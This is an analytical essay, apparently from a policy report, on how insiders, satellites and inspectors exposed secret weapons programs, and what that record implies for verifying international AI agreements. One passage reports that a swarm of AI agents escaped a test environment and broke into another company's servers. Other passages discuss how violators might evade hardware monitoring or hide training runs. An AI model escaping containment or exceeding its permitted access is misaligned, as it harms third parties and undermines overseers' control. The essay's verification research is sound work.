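Insiders usually become known when they flee, go to prison or talk to journalists. Vladimir Pasechnik and the Iraqi engineer fled, and Dieter Gerhardt went to prison. An agent who reports for 20 years and then quietly retires leaves no public trace, so the record probably includes a larger share of defectors than of recruited agents.

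On the narrow count, insiders supplied one of the seven first tips and may have supplied four more. If they supplied two of those four, their total would rise to three of seven, or 43 percent. Only the Iraqi engineer's tip could be removed from their count, so secrecy is more likely to make the count too low than too high.

Confirmation is less exposed to this problem, because a government that wants to persuade others usually has to show them some evidence.

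### What Libya and Syria left out of their declarations

Nobody can list the programs that were never found, but what emerges after a government that declared its weapons loses power offers a partial substitute. Two of the best examples involve chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stocks and destroy them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do.

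Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, soon after giving up its nuclear program. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* reports that by February 2011 Libya had destroyed about 55 percent of the bulk mustard agent it had declared. Muammar Gaddafi fell later that year. The new authorities reported two sites he had kept hidden and sent the OPCW a formal declaration on November 28. Inspectors who visited in January 2012 confirmed that there was undeclared mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and determined that some artillery shells were chemical munitions.

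IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures* described several hundred munitions loaded with mustard, but an OPCW spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* said the shells were empty. He was probably wrong, because officials described hundreds of mustard-filled shells when Libya finished destroying them in early 2014. US officials suspected that Iran had supplied the shells, according to a newspaper report cited in Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. If so, people in two countries could have revealed them, but none is publicly known to have done so during the seven years when Libya was supposedly disarming.

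Syria's omissions were much larger. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention in 2013, soon after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. By the end of 2014 all the chemicals it had declared were out of the country, but the OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the organization had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in the program.

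After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors start visiting those places. By May 2026 the inspectors had been to more than 20, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared before anyone could secure them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

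That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that the bombs matched those dropped in two attacks in 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its arsenal. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that its findings needed careful checking. But Syria's new government accepted the findings and declared 42 of the bombs. In August the OPCW verified that those 42 had been destroyed.

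The search for chemical weapons in Syria continues. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using them (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubted that his country would ever make a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search for remnants (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

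The OPCW had known for a decade that Syria's account was wrong, but it could not find the bombs. People who had worked on the program began talking to inspectors once the new government arranged interviews, and The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reported that 18 suspects were in custody. Some of them presumably knew about the hidden weapons while Assad was in power. Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that a change of government had brought the weapons into the open after years of sanctions and military strikes had failed to do so.

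Three other declarations have faced a similar test. Syria's nuclear declaration had omitted a reactor and tons of uranium metal. South Africa's account of its bomb program held up, as did Iraq's claim before the 2003 invasion that it had no germ weapons left. Counting Libya's and Syria's chemical declarations, three of the five were seriously incomplete. Governments that fall may be more deceptive than most, but the result makes it hard to assume that outsiders have found everything.

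If three programs like the seven had stayed hidden, willing insiders would have helped to expose 2 of 10, or 20 percent. If seven such programs had stayed hidden, they would have helped to expose 2 of 14, or 14 percent. Counting hidden programs also lowers the success rates of satellites and inspectors. It probably lowers the satellites' rate more, because an undiscovered program is more likely to be a germ laboratory or a small centrifuge hall than a reactor in the desert.

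*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, referred to 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Syria's reactor was nearly finished that year, but nobody compiling such a list could have known about it.

Some of the insiders' successes may also be missing, as Taiwan's very nearly was. If an employee's warning leads one government to privately press another, and the second quietly closes its plant, neither has much reason to tell anyone.

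### Five more nuclear programs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter, and laboratories traced it to a nuclear explosion. President Harry Truman announced the test on September 23. US intelligence agencies had thought 1953 the most likely date, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had predicted it would take 20 years. The agencies misjudged the timing, but they had detected the program. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany had reported that the factory was shipping large amounts of pure calcium, a material for making uranium metal, to the Soviet Union. He was an informant at a supplier, so he belongs only in the broad count. According to Jackson's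 summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton argues that American nuclear intelligence had done better against Germany because Groves controlled all of it.

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, with French help. Photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes that year supplied the first tip, but Washington did not conclude until late 1960 that the site was a secret reactor. Newspapers then reported it, and Israel said the reactor was for peaceful research. By 1974 US agencies believed that Israel had made nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* of London dozens of photographs from inside the plant, which the paper published in October 1986. Experts who studied his account concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents had abducted Vanunu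 from Rome a few days before publication, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Taiwan began pursuing a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American officials knew of its plans within a few years, and in the late 1970s they made it stop work on extracting plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, says the CIA recruited him in the early 1980s. He reported secretly on the renewed weapons effort until January 1988, when the agency got him out of the country. The United States then forced Taiwan to shut down its largest research reactor and abandon a plutonium facility. Both governments tried to keep this quiet, but the news leaked that March. Chang gave his own full account only in 2016. Unlike any confirmed insider in the original seven cases, he helped to stop a program that was still running and had not yet produced a weapon.

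North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon showed up in American satellite images in the early 1980s. When inspectors first arrived in 1992, the government declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The IAEA's samples instead indicated at least three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Satellite images also showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared, and it refused to let inspectors examine them. No insider is publicly known to have helped expose the reactor or the undeclared reprocessing.

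South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. It was preparing the fuller declaration required by the Additional Protocol, which it had recently accepted. After the agency's samples raised questions, it also admitted to extracting a little plutonium in 1982. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The quantities were tiny, and the experiments barely qualify as a weapons program. Still, South Korea disclosed the enrichment without having lost a war or changed its government, mainly because new rules required it to report more.

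### How the five programs change the insider share

This table adds the five programs to the best reading of the original seven. Vanunu counts as a source of public disclosure, Chang as a source of confirmation, and the engineer in Germany, under the broad count, as the source of a first tip.

| Stage | Narrow count, 7 programs | Narrow count, 12 programs | Broad count, 7 programs | Broad count, 12 programs |
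|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tip | 1 (14 percent) | 1 (8 percent) | 2 (29 percent) | 3 (25 percent) |
| Confirmation | 1 (14 percent) | 2 (17 percent) | 2 (29 percent) | 3 (25 percent) |
| Public disclosure | 1 (14 percent) | 2 (17 percent) | 2 (29 percent) | 3 (25 percent) |
| At least one stage | 2 (29 percent) | 4 (33 percent) | 5 (71 percent) | 8 (67 percent) |

The overall shares barely change. For willing insiders at any stage, the 95 percent interval narrows only from 8–64 percent to 14–61 percent. Leaving out South Korea would raise willing insiders' share to 36 percent. Dating Israel's public disclosure to 1960, when newspapers reported the reactor but not the arsenal, would lower it to 25 percent.

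The balance between the stages changes more, because none of the five additional programs has a documented first tip from an insider, while two have an insider at a later stage. This pattern fits Pasechnik's role in the Soviet case. Secrecy could also explain it, since first tips are easier to hide than later evidence.

The five are not a random sample either. People remember the programs in Israel and Taiwan partly because of Vanunu and Chang, whereas a program that ended without a spy or a scandal gets much less attention. Ten of the twelve programs were nuclear, and in three of those, willing insiders supplied at least one stage. Adding 15 nuclear programs without such insiders would lower the share from 30 percent to 12 percent.

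### How accurate nuclear intelligence has been

Alex Bollfrass, who studied Cold War intelligence on nuclear programs, wrote in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, he wrote, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. He argued that people judge agencies too harshly because inquiries and news investigations expose their failures and seldom their routine successes.

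Bollfrass counted estimates, not programs, so the agencies could have a good record even though they missed Iraq's calutrons. His summary does not say how he scored an estimate that was right about a country's ambitions but wrong about its facilities. The agencies also produced many estimates about countries that were not close to a bomb, and those are easier to get right.

In a hypothetical example, an agency assesses 20 countries every year for ten years, making 200 estimates. If it misses Iraq's calutron program in each of the nine years from 1982 to 1990 and gets everything else right, it scores 95.5 percent, and all its errors are underestimates. An agency can therefore score highly while missing a country's largest nuclear effort for almost a decade.

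Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on large, complex programs and better where IAEA inspections were stricter. He suggested that inspectors make secret work harder to hide even if they only check declared material. But Iraq hid work at Tuwaitha even though the IAEA inspected the site.

Montgomery and Mount reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of errors. *Misunderestimation* examined US intelligence on 16 of its 25 states and found that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates. It blamed mainly the influence of policy, but also organizational habits and cultural biases. Montgomery reported a similar result in 2010. Koch wrote in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery had found overestimates in nine of 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount published a later version of the study in 2014 as *Misestimation*.

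The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, so they gave agencies no credit for correctly dismissing the rest. They also apparently gave each country a single verdict, whereas Bollfrass scored many estimates. An agency can also overestimate some parts of a country's program and underestimate others. Analysts might miss a hidden plant and still expect a bomb too soon because they assume the known plants will run without trouble. They could easily have overestimated Libya's progress, for instance, while missing some of its purchases.

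A third study, Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), gives a result between the two. It covers nearly 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Of those that could be tested, nearly 80 percent were correct. Accuracy was very poor in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early mistakes. An average over several decades can therefore hide long periods when the same agencies were unreliable.

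These scores do not show which sources the analysts used, so they cannot be used to determine how often insiders helped. They also do not measure whether anyone acted on the estimates. Riehle, in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, treats influence on decision-makers as a separate test from accuracy and finds both tests imperfect. Curveball's reports, for example, would have passed the test of influence despite being inaccurate.

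Later discoveries can also change the scores. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program. That November North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The Americans may have exaggerated how far the work had progressed in 2002, but they had been right to suspect an enrichment program.

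## What the record suggests for agreements on AI

Some proposals for agreements on AI rely most on insiders where other evidence is weakest, but the record of secret weapons programs is least encouraging in such cases.

### What the proposals expect of insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, describes six "layers" of verification for large AI projects, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

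Under the proposed whistleblower program, staff would regularly visit a nearby building secured by the inspecting side, because a government determined to suppress reports could watch its employees and tamper with their computers. All relevant staff would go, and every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could identify an informant by who visited or how long they stayed.

During the visit, employees would read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. For example, an engineer might see that a cluster of chips is listed as idle in March but know that it ran at full capacity. The engineer could report this without knowing what the chips were doing. This would help address a problem seen in the Soviet germ weapons program, where most employees knew too little to recognize a violation.

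Interviews are meant to catch inconsistencies, so interviewees would often reveal information by accident, which would not count as an insider's report. Intelligence agencies could recruit agents, but they could also intercept messages or break into computers. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel layers "unclear". Whistleblowing and interviews, for instance, depend on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are or how well they lie.

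In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Their treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to train an AI model and require approval for using more than 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100s, a common high-end AI chip, or their equivalent would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban some AI research and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban.

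In June 2026 one of the treaty's drafters examined the research ban separately in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher lists 28 possible measures and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons work, because only chips and data centers leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

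Secret AI research therefore resembles a germ weapons program more than a nuclear one. In one of the two biological cases, an insider supplied decisive evidence, but only after almost 18 years. In the other, Iraq, no insider is known to have done so directly. Scher hopes to improve on this record by offering informants rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. He models the rewards on a US program for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

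### How AI staff compare with weapons staff

Employees of an AI company today have much more freedom than Soviet weapons scientists had. But a government that broke an agreement might not leave the work to an ordinary company, so the table treats a secret state project separately. The table's last column is conjecture.

| | Secret weapons programs | AI companies today | A secret state AI project |
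|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | From about 18 researchers (Iraq's germ program in the late 1980s) to 65,000 people (the Soviet program) | Hundreds to more than 1,000 named contributors per model | As few as possible |
| Travel and changing jobs | Often tightly controlled | Generally free | Probably controlled |
| Legal risk of speaking | Prison or execution in several countries | Mainly dismissal and lawsuits | Probably prison or worse |
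| Belief that the work is dangerous | Cover stories hid the purpose from many | Widely and openly discussed | Likely, but leaders could say that rivals are cheating |
| Buildings and purchases | From a large reactor to an ordinary-looking laboratory | Large data centers and specialized chips | Large for training, small for research |
| Speed | Years or decades | Often months between models | Months, if the chips are already in place |

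Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who could notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centers. Even so, the counts are closer to the size of the workforce in South Africa's bomb program, which no employee is known to have exposed, than to the 27,000 people who worked on Iraq's nuclear program.

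The number of potential informants may also fall as AI systems take over research. Scher expects that a violator will eventually need only chips and a capable model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then be a potential informant.

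Freedom to travel removes a large practical obstacle for insiders who want to expose a program. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet program during a visit to France, and the Iraqi engineer had to reach an American checkpoint. An AI engineer at an ordinary company can resign and fly abroad. A secret state project, however, could select people for loyalty and keep them under surveillance.

Scher informally guesses that a treaty making the research illegal would reduce the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. But anyone who did join a banned project would have to admit to a crime to report it, so a whistleblower program would probably have to offer immunity as well as money.

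AI workers are also more likely to have heard that their work could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. But he still runs an AI company, so believing that the work is dangerous does not necessarily make people quit, let alone inform on colleagues. Managers of a secret AI project could also tell their staff that the other side was cheating, as managers at Soviet military institutes did.

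### AI employees who have spoken to outsiders

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories asked companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Platformer noted that they gave few details. The letter is evidence that some AI staff will criticize their employers in public, but not that they will reveal a specific hidden violation.

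A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows the possible downsides of dealing with outsiders. In July the company had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a letter that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI might have limited the audit.

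On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons.

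The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

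The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak clearly had permission to talk to METR, but he could have shared more than he was allowed to. The reason Wang says she was given had nothing to do with METR, which could mean that the cases were separate or that the reason was a pretext.

None of the three is known to have exposed a hidden violation. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in and invited METR to investigate, so Korbak's role was closer to that of the South African bomb workers the IAEA interviewed than to Pasechnik's. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could still discourage others from reporting. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

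A formal agreement could reduce such disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may give inspectors, for instance a general description of a violation but not a copy of the model. A company and an employee could still disagree about what the employee had said, but they would have a shared rule for judging it.

### The chance that someone reports a violation

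The Soviet program produced one decisive defector in roughly 540,000 employee-years. A secret AI project that employed 500 people for two years would total 1,000 employee-years. At the Soviet rate, the chance of at least one decisive defector would be about 0.2 percent.

That figure should not be used as a forecast. The rate comes from a single defector, so statistical uncertainty alone means it could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1 percent. Most Soviet employees also did not know that their work was offensive, and counting only those who did raises the figure to about 23 percent. The Soviet rate also leaves out weaker reports that might have prompted an inspection, and it comes from a police state with no reward program.

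It is more useful to calculate how high the reporting rate would have to be. If reports arrive at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N/R), where N is the number of employee-years and R is the number of employee-years per report. The last column of the table is for a much smaller project, with 50 people working for six months.

| Assumed rate | 500 people, two years | 50 people, six months |
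|---|---|---|
| One per 540,000 employee-years (Soviet, all 30,000 staff) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| One per 5,000 (Iraq's nuclear staff after the 1991 war) | 18% | 0.5% |
| One per 3,900 (Soviet staff cleared to know) | 23% | 0.6% |
| One per 1,443 | 50% | 1.7% |
| One per 434 | 90% | 5.6% |
| One per 36 | Almost 100% | 50% |

For a 50 percent chance of a report from the larger project, the reporting rate must be about 374 times the basic Soviet rate and nearly three times the rate for cleared Soviet staff. That may be achievable, since it means each employee would have about a 1 in 720 chance of reporting over the two years.

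However, colleagues do not decide independently whether to report a secret project. They pass the same screening, hear the same justification and fear the same punishment. If half of all secret projects were so well guarded that nobody would ever report them, the average chance of a report could not exceed 50 percent, no matter how many people worked on each one.

Even if the chance of a report within two years is 50 percent, the chance of one in the first three months is only about 8 percent, assuming a constant rate.

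The same numbers determine how much a government should be reassured by the absence of reports. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is running a secret project, and two years pass without a report. If a real project would have had a 50 percent chance of producing one in that time, the government should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. If the chance was only 0.2 percent, its estimate should barely change.

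### How much a violation would leave to see

In December 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed information about how it trains its models. Kaplan (2026) shared the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), they included models that had advanced the state of the art.

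The table converts operations into equipment on the assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Weapons site for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts | About a quarter of the capacity of the substation at Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant |
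| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 15 times the power of a 10,000-centrifuge plant |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 1.5 times the power of that centrifuge plant |

Newer chips or a longer run would reduce these numbers. A project that uses 45 megawatts is easy to see, but observers might not recognize its purpose, as happened at Tarmiya. A secret training run could also take place in a well-known data center. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so others had most of it.

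On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) thought Anthropic's figures looked like "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that saying "most" models left room for the largest ones to have used more. The figures are certainly bad news for a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations, but they are less damaging to the draft treaty, whose limit is 100 times lower.

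McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. A lower threshold covers more models but requires inspectors to find smaller projects. At 10²⁴, a violator would need little more power than the hidden centrifuge plant that specialists consider nearly impossible to detect from a distance.

The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities would make large secret training runs much harder. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but they could support much of the research Scher describes. He points out that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want more chips. If they used a monitored data center, inspectors could review its training code for undeclared methods.

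Purchases are probably a better source of early warnings than buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a new data center also needs builders, electrical equipment and maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, which would give outsiders another place to look for informants. Libya's nuclear program probably came to light through somebody among its foreign suppliers. A government that already had enough chips would avoid much of this risk of exposure.

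### Warnings measured in years, progress measured in months

In the seven weapons programs, the median lag was about 8 years to the first tip and 16 to confirmation. An eight-year lag ending in December 2026 would have begun before OpenAI released GPT-2.

AI progress has also been accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data through late 2025, found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year.

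Comparing these speeds directly makes the weapons record look worse than it was, because making enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes years. Outsiders confirmed four of the five nuclear programs before they produced a usable weapon. To be useful, a warning must arrive before the dangerous step. At Natanz in Iran and at South Africa's test site, the first tip came about a year after construction began. A similar warning might be early enough if a violator first had to build a data center, but not if it used an existing one for a 90-day training run.

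Confirmation also takes time. Even with inspectors already in Iraq, confirming the calutrons took about two months. A similar delay would last for most of a 90-day AI training run.

A trained model is also harder to take away than a bomb. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so an inventory like the one inspectors checked in South Africa would not reveal the copy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that detecting a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". That information could still help other governments prepare or impose penalties. The prospect of exposure might also deter a violator, but exposure would not undo what the violator had already learned to build.

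### Insiders or hardware checks and inspections

Monitoring equipment can operate while a model is training and doesn't need an insider to come forward, so it could give the early warning that insiders seldom gave about weapons programs. The main problem is that much of it is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Precise measurements might also require a separate device for almost every AI chip in a data center, which would mean installing millions of them.

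Company records are easier to collect, but companies can falsify them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose logs that would account for all of a company's computing. They say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing, the error could still matter, because a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could divert 60,000 of them and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

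There are precedents for human inspectors, but no international body yet has the authority to send them to check on AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods. Krawec considers mandatory hardware inventories sound in concept but hard to introduce soon, because nobody could compel companies to submit them. Researchers could much more easily build a public database of news, research papers and shipping records, though it would probably catch careless violators more often than careful ones.

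Companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. When Anthropic invited METR to assess it, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

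Governments would have similar worries about one another. Daley argues that the data inspectors need can also reveal a rival's industrial and military secrets, and that better analysis improves both the monitoring and the spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

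Whistleblower programs avoid some of these difficulties. Governments could set them up quickly, and an informant could answer a narrow question instead of handing over a company's data. Employees can also reveal an undeclared site, whereas monitoring equipment covers only the chips it is attached to. Scher therefore favors automated monitoring for declared organizations and relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find covert ones.

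That division makes sense, but it relies on the source with the least certain record to detect covert research, where the physical evidence is weakest. In the seven weapons cases, probably no willing employee exposed a program in time to stop it. Taiwan's Chang Hsien-yi did, but as a CIA agent, not through an official reporting program. An agreement should therefore not permit a dangerously large stock of unmonitored chips on the assumption that somebody would report its misuse.

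Reports must also be able to trigger inspections. Curveball's false story about germ laboratories did so much damage partly because nobody could check it in Iraq for almost three years. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for allegations that others can confirm, and confirming them requires access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. An AI agreement would need a procedure that governments were willing to use within days.

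Hardware checks and insiders would be more effective together, because a violator may need extra people to defeat the hardware. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval, and that many people at the manufacturer learn of it. If a secret project of 500 people has a 50 percent chance of being reported over two years, the same rate per person gives a project of 50 people a chance of about 7 percent. Expanding that project to 250 people to evade the checks would raise the chance to about 29 percent. The increase could be smaller if the violator chose the extra people carefully, or larger if some worked for foreign suppliers it could not control.
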